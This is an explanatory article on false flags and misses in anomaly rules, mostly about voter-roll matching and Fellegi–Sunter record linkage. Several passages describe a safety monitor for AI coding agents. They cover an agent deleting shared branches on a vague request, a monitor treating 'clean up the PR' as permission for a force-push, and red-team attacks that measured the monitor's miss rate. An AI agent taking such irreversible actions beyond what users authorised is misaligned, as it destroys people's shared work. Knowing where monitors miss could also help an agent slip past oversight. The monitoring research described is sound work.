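# Error tradeoffs in anomaly rules that judge whether a record or action is legitimate

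## What does an anomaly rule decide, and how can it be wrong?

An anomaly rule flags a record or an action that has an unusual or suspicious feature. Election offices run such rules on voter rolls, security teams run them on network traffic, and software companies now run them on the commands that AI agents issue. Each rule has to separate legitimate cases from illegitimate ones when nobody has time to investigate them all. Because the rule relies only on these features, it can flag a legitimate case, such as an honest voter who happens to share a name and a birthday with a stranger, or miss an illegitimate one. Whoever sets the rule has to decide how much of each error to accept. Statisticians have had a theory of that choice since the 1960s for record linkage, which is the problem of deciding whether two records describe the same person.

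### Two examples

One simple rule for checking American voter rolls treats two registrations with the same first name, last name and date of birth as one person registered twice. The Interstate Crosscheck Program, a consortium of states that pooled their registration lists, ran this rule over more than 45 million records in 2012 and flagged more than a million. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) examines the 100,140 pairs that Crosscheck sent to Iowa before the 2012 election. For 34,900 of the pairs, both states held the last four digits of a Social Security number. Crosscheck's rule did not use those digits, so they can be used to check it. Two different people with the same name and birth date would share them by chance about once in 10,000 times. The digits matched in 25,987 pairs and differed in 8,913, so roughly three quarters of these pairs were one person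 with two registrations and the rest were two people.

The other example involves an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a second model, the monitor, reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands and blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on a program's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic says the monitor should block this command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

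But the user may have meant the shared ones. The command would be the same, and blocking it would be a mistake. Whether the deletion is legitimate depends on what the user wanted, which the monitor can only infer from a few typed words. Monitors now make such judgements routinely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of the company's subscription plans in August.

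### Unusual, suspicious, illegitimate

Both examples conflate three properties. A case is *unusual* if it departs from some baseline or if few other cases are like it. It is *suspicious* if it resembles known illegitimate cases. It is *illegitimate* if it is in fact what the rule exists to catch. Anyone with the data can compute how unusual a case is, and someone who knows past abuses can say how suspicious it looks, but the data may not show whether it is legitimate.

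Computer security researchers have long treated unusual activity as illegitimate. In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed that intruders use a system abnormally, so software could find them by looking for abnormal use. In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, Gates and Taylor (2006) objected that later researchers had extended this premise from single machines to whole networks with little checking, and had added its converse, that abnormal activity is malicious. They collected evidence against both. They cite work by Lakhina and colleagues that sorted network anomalies into eight classes, only four of which (such as worms and denial-of-service attacks) were potentially malicious. The others included equipment outages and sudden surges of visitors to a popular site. An earlier study traced network anomalies in one computer science department to causes including a new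 protocol and a graduate student's project.

Attacks can also be common. On one day at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 138 outside machines each scanned at least 25,000 of the laboratory's addresses. Together they made about 8 million connection attempts, more than double the number of incoming connections that succeeded. If scanning counts as an attack, a rule that flagged rare events there would have missed the attackers and flagged some legitimate traffic. A detector that is very good at finding anomalies can therefore still be poor at finding wrongdoing. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of methods for scoring anomalies, makes the same point.

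Suspicion is a better guide than rarity, but it still produces false alarms. According to *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), false alarms in working security systems are rarely random and come from legitimate work that resembles an attack. An administrator who copies a whole database before moving it to a new server does much of what a thief would do. If the copying happens every night, the rule will flag it every night, and the same few people will face most of the false accusations.

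Judging a record or action illegitimate requires a standard, and the standard can differ from place to place. Gates and Taylor give the example of peer-to-peer file sharing, which a military site may forbid and a university may regard as normal. The ambiguity matters more with voter rolls. People who move often leave an old registration behind, so a duplicate registration may be harmless, while voting twice is not. Of the 25,987 known duplicates in the Iowa data, Goel and colleagues found that fewer than ten produced two votes in 2012. For the same people, the rule was right about three times in four if its target was duplicate registration, but wrong nearly every time if its target was double voting. Public reports of such searches can lead readers to confuse the two targets. WWAY's *Nearly 130K duplicate voter registrations found between three states* (2026) reported that the Public Interest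 Legal Foundation, a legal group, told officials in Florida, North Carolina and Ohio about roughly 130,000 interstate duplicates shortly before the 2026 midterm elections. That figure is a count of registrations, not an estimate of how many people voted twice.

### The two errors and their rates

Once the standard is fixed, a rule can make two kinds of error. It can flag a legitimate case (a false flag, which statisticians call a "false positive") or fail to flag an illegitimate one (a miss, or "false negative"). Suppose a rule examines 10,000 cases, of which 100 are illegitimate. It flags 80 of those 100 and 99 of the 9,900 legitimate cases.

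| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegitimate | 80 | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Legitimate | 99 (false flags) | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

Four rates summarise the table:

- The base rate, written π, is the share of all cases that are illegitimate: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.
- The false-flag rate is the share of legitimate cases that the rule flags: 99 of 9,900, or 1%.
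- The miss rate is the share of illegitimate cases that the rule fails to flag: 20 of 100, or 20%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are illegitimate: 80 of 179, or about 45%.

Precision follows from the other three. With f for the false-flag rate and m for the miss rate,

precision = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f].

The numerator is the share of all cases that the rule flags correctly, here 0.8%. The denominator adds the share it flags wrongly, here 0.99%. When π is very small, wrong flags can far outnumber correct ones even if f is low.

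People often confuse these rates because each has a different denominator. The rule in the table flags only 1% of legitimate cases, but 55% of its flags are wrong. An official who hears "1% false positives" and concludes that a flagged person is 99% likely to be guilty has treated a share of legitimate cases as a share of flags. People can also mistake the share of flags that are wrong for the false-flag rate. A US Department of Homeland Security program checks voter rolls for possible noncitizens, and News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) reported that 22% of the people it flagged turned out to be citizens. This is a share of the flags, so precision is 78%. The false-flag rate is the number of wrongly flagged citizens divided by the number of citizens the program checked, and it could be far lower than 22%. Neither figure measures how many noncitizens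 the program missed.

Overall accuracy is an even worse summary. The rule in the table is right in 9,881 of 10,000 cases, or 98.8%, but a rule that never flagged anything would be right in 99%.

### Moving the threshold, and getting better evidence

Many rules compute a score and flag every case above a threshold. Because the scores of legitimate and illegitimate cases overlap, any threshold puts some cases on the wrong side. With a lower threshold, the rule in the example might catch 90 of the 100 illegitimate cases while flagging 495 legitimate ones. The miss rate halves to 10%, the false-flag rate rises to 5%, and precision drops to about 15%. With a higher threshold, it might catch only 60 and flag 20 legitimate cases, for a precision of 75% and a miss rate of 40%. These numbers are invented, but lowering a threshold generally reduces misses and increases false flags. Anthropic built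 both settings into one monitor. A quick first check, instructed to err on the side of blocking, misses few dangerous commands but stops a good deal of harmless work. A slower second check reviews whatever the first one stopped and clears most of the false flags, but it also lets a few more dangerous commands through.

Adding a condition to a rule often amounts to moving the threshold. The National Research Council's *Improving State Voter Registration Databases* (2010) notes that requiring the same name and birth date produces far fewer false matches than requiring the same name alone. But each additional field that must agree exactly raises the chance that a typing error will hide a true match. If first name, last name and year of birth each contain errors 3% of the time, a rule requiring exact agreement on all three will miss about 9% of true matches.

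Better evidence can reduce both errors because it separates the scores of the two groups. In the Iowa data, Social Security digits show that 8,913 pairs of records belong to different people, which removes those false flags. If the digits and the birth date agree, the rule can also accept "Bill" for "William" and so recover matches that an exact comparison of names would miss. How much each agreement should count depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the agreement is if the records belong to one person than if they belong to two. But good evidence is often missing or off limits. About 65% of the Iowa pairs lacked the digits on at least one side, and the federal identity check for voters uses four digits instead of nine to protect privacy.

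For an AI monitor, better evidence usually means knowing more about the setting in which a command will run. Sending code to a team's private repository is routine, but sending the same code to a public one may be a leak, so a monitor that knows the destination can tell the two commands apart. Anthropic gave its monitor this kind of information after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had attacked it with synthetic examples of misbehaviour. The miss rate across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw, fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic did not publish a false-flag rate for the same change, so some of the improvement may have come from flagging more harmless commands.

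### When a match counts for a person, and when it counts against

When officials search the voter roll for duplicate registrations, or compare it with lists of felons or of the dead, a match counts against the voter. In the identity check under the Help America Vote Act of 2002, states compare a new voter's application with driver's licence records or, if the applicant has no licence, with Social Security records. A match in this check counts in the applicant's favour, and the rule flags people for whom it finds none.

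Matching can fail in two ways. A false match joins the records of two people, and a missed match fails to join two records of one person. In a felon search, a false match wrongly flags an eligible voter who resembles a felon on paper, and a missed match leaves an ineligible person on the roll. In an identity check, a false match lets through an application with somebody else's details, and a missed match puts an honest applicant under suspicion. "False positive" is therefore an ambiguous term in this field, because a false positive match is a false flag in the felon search but a miss in the identity check.

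The two errors also affect different people. False matches fall mostly on people with common names. The National Research Council estimates that the country has between 1.5 and 3 people called John Smith for every date of birth. Missed matches fall on people whose names vary between documents, such as women who changed their surname at marriage. The Council gives the example of a Tom T Bowden who is listed as Taylor T Bowden in his Social Security record. Even though the birth date and number agree, the Social Security Administration would return "no match found" because it requires the first name to match exactly. In 2007 only 55% of its voter registration queries found a match, against about 88% of queries that used the full number. The two groups of applicants may have differed, but it is hard to believe that nearly half of the first group were bogus. Depending on the state, some applicants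 without a match could vote if they brought identification to the polls, while a Florida law, under challenge in court in 2009, barred them from registering at all.

Whether strict matching is cautious depends on what a match does to the person. Requiring exact agreement protects voters in a felon search, where a match can remove them from the rolls, but harms them in an identity check, where they need a match to confirm who they are. American practice has at times done the reverse of what would protect voters. Florida's felon search before the 2000 election accepted a last name if 80% of its letters agreed. The Council reports that about 15% of the names removed should have stayed, but its source for that figure is a newspaper opinion article. The Social Security check required exact names, although looser matching would have helped honest applicants. As far as the Council could learn, nobody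 had tested the check's criteria before using them.

Anthropic's monitor for AI agents compares a command first with a list of forbidden kinds of action, where a match counts against the command, and then with the user's request, where a match counts in its favour. A false match with the list can stop a harmless command, while a false match with the request can let a dangerous one through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but misjudged what the request authorised. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), and the monitor treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code.

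## How does record linkage weigh evidence and reach a decision?

The name criteria in Florida's felon search and the Social Security check are pass-or-fail, and they treat common and rare names alike. Record linkage theory replaces such criteria with a score. An analyst works out how much each agreement or disagreement counts as evidence, adds up the amounts, and sets thresholds on the total. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, statisticians at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics, published the theory in 1969, building on a method that the geneticist Howard Newcombe and three colleagues had described ten years earlier. Kilss and Alvey (1985) reprint both papers in *Record Linkage Techniques—1985*.

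### Newcombe's births and marriages

Newcombe's group wanted to follow families through official records, partly to study how low doses of radiation affect people over a lifetime. As a trial, they set out to match 34,138 births in British Columbia in 1955 with the province's 114,471 marriages from 1946 to 1955. The two files had no common identifying number for couples, but both recorded surnames, first initials, birthplaces and sometimes ages. At least one of the six main items disagreed in about 10% of the true links, so a rule that required all six to agree would have missed those links.

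The computer first grouped records in which the husband's surname and the wife's maiden name had the same phonetic codes, so that many misspellings did not keep records apart. For each pair of records, it then compared the remaining items, looked up how often each agreement occurs in true links and how often by accident, and added the logarithms of the ratios. Agreement on birthplaces counted for little if husband and wife both came from British Columbia, but for a lot if one came from Switzerland and the other from New Zealand. Newcombe's group estimated that the method found 98.3% of the possible links and that 0.7% of the links it made were wrong. Using ages as well cut the number of doubtful comparisons, those with odds below about 1,000 to 1 either way, to a third.

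### From compared fields to a score

Fellegi and Sunter began with two files and all the pairs that take one record from each. Some pairs are matches and the rest are non-matches, but the analyst sees only how the fields compare. For instance, the first name and surname may agree while the birth date disagrees. Each such pattern has a probability m among matches and a probability u among non-matches. (This m is unrelated to the miss rate.) The likelihood ratio m/u measures how strongly the pattern favours a match.

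For a single field, m is the probability that the field agrees when both records describe the same person. It is below 1 because people mistype, use nicknames and change their names. The field's u is the probability that it agrees by chance when the records describe two different people. Resnick, in *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm*, gives the example of month of birth, where u is about 1/12 and m should be at least 0.9. With m at 0.9, agreement is about 11 times as probable for a match as for a non-match.

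If the fields are independent, which is a large assumption, the ratio for a whole pattern is the product of the ratios for its fields. Analysts usually take logarithms so that they can add instead of multiplying. The match weight of a field is

- log₂(m/u) if the field agrees,
- log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)) if it disagrees,
- zero if either record lacks it.

Each additional unit of weight doubles the likelihood ratio, and ten units multiply it by about a thousand.

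A field can be weak evidence for a match when it agrees but strong evidence against one when it disagrees. Suppose two records of the same person give the same sex 99% of the time, and two records of different people do so half the time. Agreement on sex then adds only 1 unit to the match weight, but disagreement subtracts 5.6. Fellegi, in *Tutorial on the Fellegi-Sunter Model for Record Linkage*, therefore advised analysts not to use only fields that distinguish well between people. A field with few possible values is worth comparing if clerks seldom record it wrongly.

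### A worked example

Take three fields with the following probabilities, which are invented but plausible.

| Field | m | u | m/u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | +6.6 | −4.3 |
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.002 | 475 | +8.9 | −4.3 |
| Birth date | 0.98 | 0.00005 | 19,600 | +14.3 | −5.6 |

If all three agree, the likelihood ratio is 95 × 475 × 19,600, or about 8.8 × 10⁸, and the total weight is 29.7. The probability that the records describe one person depends on both this ratio and how rare matches are among the pairs.

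One disagreement costs more than the weight of the lost agreement, because the analyst must also add a negative weight. If the first name disagrees, the total falls by 10.9 to 18.8, and the ratio drops to about 470,000. If the birth date disagrees instead, the total falls by 19.9 to 9.8, and the ratio is only about 900. Three fields that either agree or disagree make eight patterns:

| Fields that agree | Share of matches | Share of non-matches | Total weight |
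|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 88.4% | 1 in a billion | 29.7 |
| Surname and birth date | 4.7% | 1 in 10 million | 18.8 |
| First name and birth date | 4.7% | 5 in 10 million | 16.5 |
| First name and surname | 1.8% | 2 in 100,000 | 9.8 |
| Birth date only | 0.25% | 5 in 100,000 | 5.6 |
| Surname only | 0.1% | 0.2% | −1.1 |
| First name only | 0.1% | 1% | −3.4 |
| None | 0.005% | 98.8% | −14.3 |

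A rule like Crosscheck's would accept only the first pattern and miss 11.6% of the matches here. The weights show which other patterns to accept and in what order.

### Three decisions

For each pair, the rule declares a link (the records describe one person), a non-link (they describe two), or a possible link, which goes to a clerk for review. Fellegi and Sunter set a level for each of the two errors the rule can make without a clerk. The level μ is the share of non-matches that the rule links, and λ is the share of matches that it declares non-links. In a search for duplicate registrations, μ is the false-flag rate and λ is the miss rate. In an identity check, μ is the miss rate and λ is the false-flag rate.

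Sending every pair to a clerk would meet both error levels, so the aim is to send as few as possible. The 1969 theorem gives the best rule, which ranks the patterns from highest to lowest m/u. The rule declares links from the top down until the wrong links use up the allowance μ, and non-links from the bottom up until the wrong non-links use up λ. The pairs in between go to a clerk for review. No other rule with the same comparisons and error levels leaves fewer pairs undecided.

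In the example, suppose μ is 6 in 10 million and λ is 0.2%. The top three patterns become links and the bottom three become non-links. Two patterns go to review: pairs that agree on both names but not the birth date, and pairs that agree on the birth date alone. Together they contain about 2% of the matches and 7 in every 100,000 non-matches. Any upper threshold between 9.8 and 16.5 and any lower one between −1.1 and 5.6 would give the same result.

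An error allowance may cover only some of the pairs with a given pattern. The rule in the full theorem then assigns some of those pairs at random, though in practice an analyst can choose error levels that avoid splitting a pattern. If the allowed levels are high enough, the two thresholds meet and no pairs are left to review. Fellegi and Sunter showed that at still higher levels, another rule would decide every pair with fewer errors of both kinds.

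The theory assumes that every possible pair is compared, but two files of 100,000 records make ten billion pairs. Most projects therefore use "blocking", as Newcombe did with his phonetic codes. They compare only records that share some feature, such as a postcode, and treat all other pairs as non-links. This lowers μ a little, but it raises λ, sometimes by a lot, because no weighting of fields can recover a match that is never compared. Winkler's *Matching and Record Linkage* describes a test on lists of petroleum sellers in which the two best blocking criteria together missed 15.1% of a set of 3,050 matches. Adding a third criterion cut the loss to 3.7%.

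### Why ordering by the ratio works

Linking a pattern adds its share of the non-matches, u, to μ and removes its share of the matches, m, from review. An analyst with a fixed limit on μ should therefore link the patterns with the highest ratio m/u first, because they remove the largest share of matches from review for each unit added to μ.

In the example, linking the pairs that agree on first name and birth date uses 5 of the 6 wrong links allowed per 10 million non-matches and settles 4.7% of the matches. Suppose the analyst instead used the same allowance for pairs that agree on both names but not the birth date. This pattern is much more common among non-matches, so the allowance would cover only one in 40 of these pairs. Linking those would settle 0.045% of the matches, about a hundredth as many.

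The full argument follows from a simple identity:

share of matches left undecided = 1 − λ − share of matches linked.

Since λ is fixed, leaving the fewest matches undecided means linking as many matches as possible without exceeding μ. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved this problem for statistical tests in 1933. Their lemma shows that, among all tests that wrongly reject a hypothesis at a given rate, the one that rejects it where the likelihood ratio is highest most often detects a true alternative. Here the hypothesis is that the records describe different people, and rejecting it means declaring a link. Swapping matches and non-matches in the same argument gives the lower threshold. Dasylva, Goussanou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage* that the method is just an application of the lemma if an analyst needs only one threshold and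 no review zone.

The rule minimises the undecided share separately among matches and among non-matches, so it is optimal whether matches are common or rare. But it is optimal only for the comparisons the analyst has chosen. A rule that uses the specific surname two records share can do better than one that uses only the fact that the surnames agree. The theorem also assumes that m and u are known, and Winkler stresses that the rule's performance depends on how well they are estimated.

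### Rare names and near agreements

The surname's u of 0.002 is an average over all surnames. To use Winkler's examples, two strangers are much more likely to share the name Smith than Vijayan, so agreement on Vijayan should weigh more.

Suppose that a share p of the population has a certain surname. Two correct records of one person will both show it with probability p, while two records of different people will both show it with probability p². The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/p, and the weight is log₂(1/p), less a small correction for errors. With the example's m of 0.95, agreement adds 6.6 for a surname that one person in 100 has and 16.5 for one that one person in 100,000 has. A pair that agrees on all three fields totals 27.4 with the common surname and 37.4 with the rare one, a thousandfold difference in the likelihood ratio. A rule that treats all names alike, as Crosscheck's did,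 does not account for this difference.

These weights depend on accurate frequencies, which the files may not supply. If "George Jones, Inc" appears once on each of two short lists of companies, it looks rare, but Winkler warns against linking the two entries on the name alone because the city may have several firms with that name. The frequencies should describe the population from which the lists come, and preferably the relevant part of it, since French surnames are common in Montreal and Hispanic ones in Los Angeles. Dasylva and colleagues add that frequency weights help most with infrequent values, whose frequencies are the hardest to estimate.

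Names can also nearly agree. In the 1980s Matthew Jaro of the US Census Bureau introduced a measure of similarity between two spellings, and used it to give "Smith" and "Smoth" a weight between those for agreement and disagreement. This works for typing errors but not for nicknames. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) gives a similarity score of 0.97 for "Robert" and "Roberta", who are probably different people, but only 0.50 for "Robert" and "Bob", who may well be the same person. Many programs therefore convert nicknames to a standard form before comparing them, but this can also cause errors because "Bobbie" may be a Robert or a Roberta.

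### Estimating m and u without knowing the matches

An analyst could find m and u by counting if the matches in a sample of pairs were already known, but agencies seldom have such a sample. The u of a field is still fairly easy to estimate, because nearly all the pairs in two large files are non-matches, so the share of all pairs that agree on the field is close to u. The m is harder to estimate, and Fellegi and Sunter proposed calculating it from outside knowledge of how often clerks misspell or omit a name and how often people change theirs.

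Fellegi and Sunter also found a way to estimate all the unknowns from the files alone. Three fields give eight patterns of agreement and disagreement, and a computer can count the share of pairs with each pattern. The eight shares add up to 1, so they supply seven separate figures. If the fields are independent among matches and among non-matches, there are also seven unknowns: three values of m, three of u, and the share of pairs that are matches. They solved the seven equations by algebra.

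Record linkage can measure error rates without knowing which pairs truly match, because agreements on different fields tend to occur in the same pairs. If the files had no people in common, a pair that agreed on surname would be no more likely than any other to agree on birth date. In real files, far more pairs agree on nearly every field than chance would produce. The excess gives the number of matches, and the occasional disagreements within it give the error rates.

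With more than three fields, analysts generally use the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts from guessed values of m and u and uses them to calculate, for each pattern, the probability that a pair with that pattern is a match. It then recalculates m and u, counting a pair with a probability of 0.7 as seven tenths of a match, and repeats both steps until the values settle. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* reports that the most widely used programs, fastLink and Splink, fit their weights this way. Resnick tested a related fitting method on 1.25 million simulated pairs, of which 50,000 were matches, and recovered every m and u to within 0.2 percentage points. But the fields were simulated to be independent, which is the method's main assumption, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when fields are dependent.

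The US Census Bureau used the EM algorithm in the 1990 census. Winkler's *Machine Learning and Record Linkage* reports a false match rate of 0.2% for that census after extensive field checks. The Bureau estimated separate values for 457 regions because the best values differed even between a city and its suburbs. Estimating new values also helped expose bad data. In one week, the review zone grew sharply in three regions, and staff traced the increase to two keypunchers who had bypassed the checks on year of birth.

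However, the algorithm only sorts pairs into two groups that differ in how often their fields agree, and these may not be the matches and the non-matches. Winkler found that when the fields include names and addresses, the algorithm tends to separate pairs at the same address from pairs at different addresses. Pairs that link a husband's record with his wife's then fall into the same group as true matches. Fitting three groups instead of two can put pairs of different people from the same household in a separate group.

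### When the fields are not independent

The independence assumption has two parts, and both are often false. It assumes that among matches, an error in one field does not make an error in another more likely, and that among non-matches, a chance agreement on one field does not make agreement on another more likely.

In Fellegi's example, two different women called Mary agree on sex because they agree on first name, so adding a weight for each counts the same coincidence twice. He suggested that independence might hold if analysts used one code for agreement on first name instead of separate codes for women's and men's names. Resnick notes that strangers who share a first name are more likely than others to share a surname, because both vary with ethnicity. First names also go in and out of fashion, so people who share one tend to be closer in age.

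Suppose a community makes up a tenth of the population. Within it, 5% of people have a certain first name and 2% a certain surname, and nobody outside it has either. If the two names are independent within the community, one person in 10,000 in the whole population has both. But the names' shares of the whole population are 0.5% and 0.2%, and multiplying these as if they were independent gives one in 100,000. Adding the two frequency weights therefore overstates the evidence tenfold, or by 3.3 units, for everyone with both names. The frequency weights do not correct this error and may make it worse, because names that are common in the community are rare in the whole population. The extra false matches then affect the community's members.

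Twins are an extreme case because they share a birth date, usually a surname, and as children an address. For this reason, Schnell and Weiand (2026) simulated multiple births in detail in *The Illusion of an Automated German Census*, which tested how well Germany could link its official registers. In the worked example, two records that agree on surname and birth date but not on first name score 18.8, enough for a link. Suppose both files cover the same 100,000 people. The model predicts about 990 pairs of different people with this pattern. If 2,000 of the 100,000 have a twin in the files with the same surname, they add about 2,000 more pairs, so there are about three times as many wrong links with this pattern as the model predicts.

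Dependence among matches has the opposite effect. Someone who marries may change surname and address in the same month. The rule subtracts a weight for each disagreement, as if the two were unrelated errors, so the total may fall below the threshold for a link. According to Winkler, Thibaudeau's study of census data found moderate dependence among matches but dramatic dependence among non-matches, many of which were pairs of relatives in one household.

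Dependence also distorts the estimates of m and u. Without labels, the method assumes that whenever fields agree together more often than independence predicts, the excess comes from matches. It can therefore overestimate the number of matches when different people's records agree because they share a household or ethnicity. Binette and Steorts (2022), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, report that actual error rates often differ from the levels analysts set, partly for this reason.

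Fellegi and Sunter knew of the problem but thought linkage "quite robust" to it if the files held enough identifying information. They were partly right, because the decisions depend on the order of the patterns and the place of the thresholds. Weights that are all too high, but in the right order, still put the best candidates first. However, the analyst can no longer interpret the score or use it to estimate the errors reliably. Later evidence largely supports their condition about identifying information. Binette and Steorts describe 2019 work by Xu and colleagues that compared the independence model with one that allowed for dependence. The two were about equally accurate when the fields discriminated well between people, but allowing for dependence gave better results when the fields discriminated poorly.

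The Fellegi–Sunter method can fail badly when the condition does not hold. *CVPL* (2026), a study of privacy risks, applied it to data altered to hide identities while keeping the correlations between fields. The method had a linkage rate of 93%, but only 13% of its links were correct. It should do much better on ordinary administrative files, which contain names and birth dates.

### What later models changed

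The most direct fix is a log-linear model with interactions, which adds terms for fields that agree together more often than independence predicts. In *A practical approach for incorporating dependence among fields in probabilistic record linkage*, Daggy, Xu and colleagues (2013) plot the correlations that the independence model leaves unexplained and add terms for the largest. Their model fitted a county health department's patient registry better than the independence model did. Resnick instead multiplies the odds by an adjustment for each pair of fields that agree, so four fields require six adjustments to be estimated.

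Each interaction term adds an unknown. With three fields, the independence model already has seven unknowns and the data supply only seven figures, so one extra term leaves more unknowns than equations. More fields supply more figures, but Dasylva and colleagues warn that some of these models still have no unique solution, however large the files. They say that researchers had used these models successfully without labelled pairs in only a handful of studies in fifty years. The designer of one of the best-fitting models in Winkler's comparison chose which interactions to include by using the true matches, which most users don't have. Another model did nearly as well by including every three-way interaction and limiting some of the probabilities to ranges seen in similar files.

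Dasylva and colleagues avoid the problem by counting, for each record in one file, the records in the other that closely resemble it. At most one of these describes the same person, and the rest resemble it by accident. The numbers of true and accidental matches follow different statistical distributions, so they can estimate how common each is from the counts without assuming that the fields are independent.

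Other researchers stopped deciding each pair on its own, since the original rule can link one birth to two marriages, or link record A to B and B to C but not A to C. For a test census in Tampa in 1985, Jaro chose the set of one-to-one pairings with the highest total weight, and only then applied the thresholds. Bayesian models since 2001 have included such constraints in the estimation. A one-to-one constraint also helps with twins. If both twins are in both files, each twin's own record scores 29.7 in the worked example and the other twin's scores 18.8, so the correct pairings have the higher total. The constraint does not help if each file contains a different twin and not the other, because there is then no correct pairing to outscore the wrong one.

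With enough labelled pairs, an analyst can train a general-purpose classifier and do without m and u. But Binette and Steorts note that neural networks need more labels than are usually available, and mention one project that used over 10 million labelled pairs. Current software therefore still commonly assumes independence between fields. The program described in *FlexRL* (2026) does too, but it warns the user when two fields such as occupation and sex are associated, and suggests merging them or dropping one. Programs can also give very different results on the same records. On part of an Italian household survey with 898 true links, fastLink found 467 of them and made 850 false ones, while FlexRL found 297 and made 103, though these figures come from a single random run.

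Better models cannot make up for information missing from the fields. Schnell and Weiand linked registers for a synthetic population of 80 million under 1,458 combinations of conditions, including the error rate, the fields available and how often officials updated the records. In some plausible scenarios, the linkage missed between 500,000 and a million matches per register.

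## When does a rare feature count against a record?

A rare feature counts against a record only if a larger share of illegitimate records than of legitimate ones have it. Many anomaly rules skip this comparison and flag whatever is rare among legitimate records, even if it is equally rare or rarer among illegitimate ones. In record linkage, by contrast, every match weight compares two probabilities, one for matches and one for non-matches.

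### Half of a likelihood ratio

If a feature appears in a share p of legitimate cases and a share q of illegitimate cases, its likelihood ratio is q/p. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule flags the features with the highest q/p, whereas the rarity rule flags those with the lowest p.

Flagging rare features lets an analyst control the false-flag rate, but not the miss rate. The analyst can rank features from rarest to most common among legitimate cases and flag from the top until the flagged features cover 1% of those cases, which makes the false-flag rate 1%. The miss rate depends on q, the distribution of features among illegitimate cases, which the analyst has not examined. If most illegitimate cases have the flagged features, the rule catches most of them. If they have the same mix of features as legitimate cases, the rule catches 1% of them, no better than flagging at random. It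 may catch even fewer if wrongdoers take care to look ordinary.

The two rules coincide if illegitimate cases fall evenly over all possible features. With 1,000 possible features, q is 0.001 for each, so the ratio is 0.001/p, which is highest for the rarest features. *Anomaly Detection with Score functions based on Nearest Neighbor Graphs* (2009) gives the same result for measured quantities. When illegitimate cases fall evenly, the share that a rule misses is proportional to the size of the region it leaves unflagged, so the best rule leaves unflagged the smallest region that holds, say, 99% of legitimate cases. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) defines this region as the target of many detection methods.

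Without an even spread, the rules agree only if q/p happens to fall as p rises, and data on legitimate cases cannot show whether it does. *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks* (2024) justifies flagging low-density data by arguing that anomalies occur less often than normal data. But a low base rate of attacks does not make their features rare. A small group of very similar attacks can form a dense cluster, as the scanners at the Berkeley laboratory did.

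### A pension file

Suppose a pension office holds a million records, and 1 in 10,000 is illegitimate because the pensioner has died and somebody still collects the money. An age above 105 occurs in 1 in 100,000 legitimate records and in 5% of illegitimate ones, so the likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.00001, or 5,000. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the odds that a record with this feature is illegitimate:

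(1/9,999) × 5,000 ≈ 0.5, or a probability of about one third.

Counting the records gives the same answer. About 10 of the 999,900 legitimate records and 5 of the 100 illegitimate ones show an age above 105. An age above 105 raises the probability that a record is illegitimate more than 3,000-fold, but an office that stopped payments based on age alone would cut off about two living pensioners for every dead one.

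The table compares this feature with three others, again with invented figures.

| Feature | Share of legitimate records | Share of illegitimate records | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a record with it is illegitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age above 105 | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 | 33% |
| A particular rare surname | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Pensioner visited the office last month | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001% |
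| No medical appointment in three years | 2% | 60% | 30 | 0.3% |

The surname is as rare as the great age, but it is not evidence against the record because it is equally rare among the living and the dead. It would be strong evidence if the question were whether two records describe the same person. A recent visit is also unusual, but it counts in the record's favour because only a living person can make one. Having no medical appointments is fairly common among the living but still counts against a record. It is weak evidence alone, but if it is independent of age within each group, great age and no appointments together have a likelihood ratio of 150,000 and raise the probability that the person has died to about 94%.

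A rule that flagged any feature found in fewer than 1 in 500 legitimate records would flag the first three and ignore the fourth. It would flag about 1,020 legitimate records and catch 5 illegitimate ones, and nearly all the people wrongly flagged would have come to the office in person. Likewise, a command that an AI agent seldom issues is not evidence of misbehaviour unless misbehaving agents issue it more often than other agents do.

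The more features a rule checks, the more legitimate records will have at least one rare feature. If a rule checks 200 unrelated features, each found in 1 of every 100 legitimate records, then 87% of legitimate records will have at least one of them.

### How rarity depends on the scale

For a measured quantity such as time, analysts usually replace the probability of a value with its density, the probability per unit of the scale. This creates another difficulty because the density changes with the unit.

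Suppose the time since a living pensioner last contacted the office follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one year, so the density at x years is e⁻ˣ. The density is 0.99 at four days (about 0.01 years) and 0.0067 at five years, so a rule that flags low densities will treat a pensioner who called four days ago as ordinary and five years of silence as suspicious. Now suppose the office stores the natural logarithm of the time instead. The new density is the old one divided by the derivative of ln x, which is 1/x, so it equals xe⁻ˣ. This is 0.0099 at four days and 0.034 at five years, so the recent caller is now more anomalous, even though both scales record the same information.

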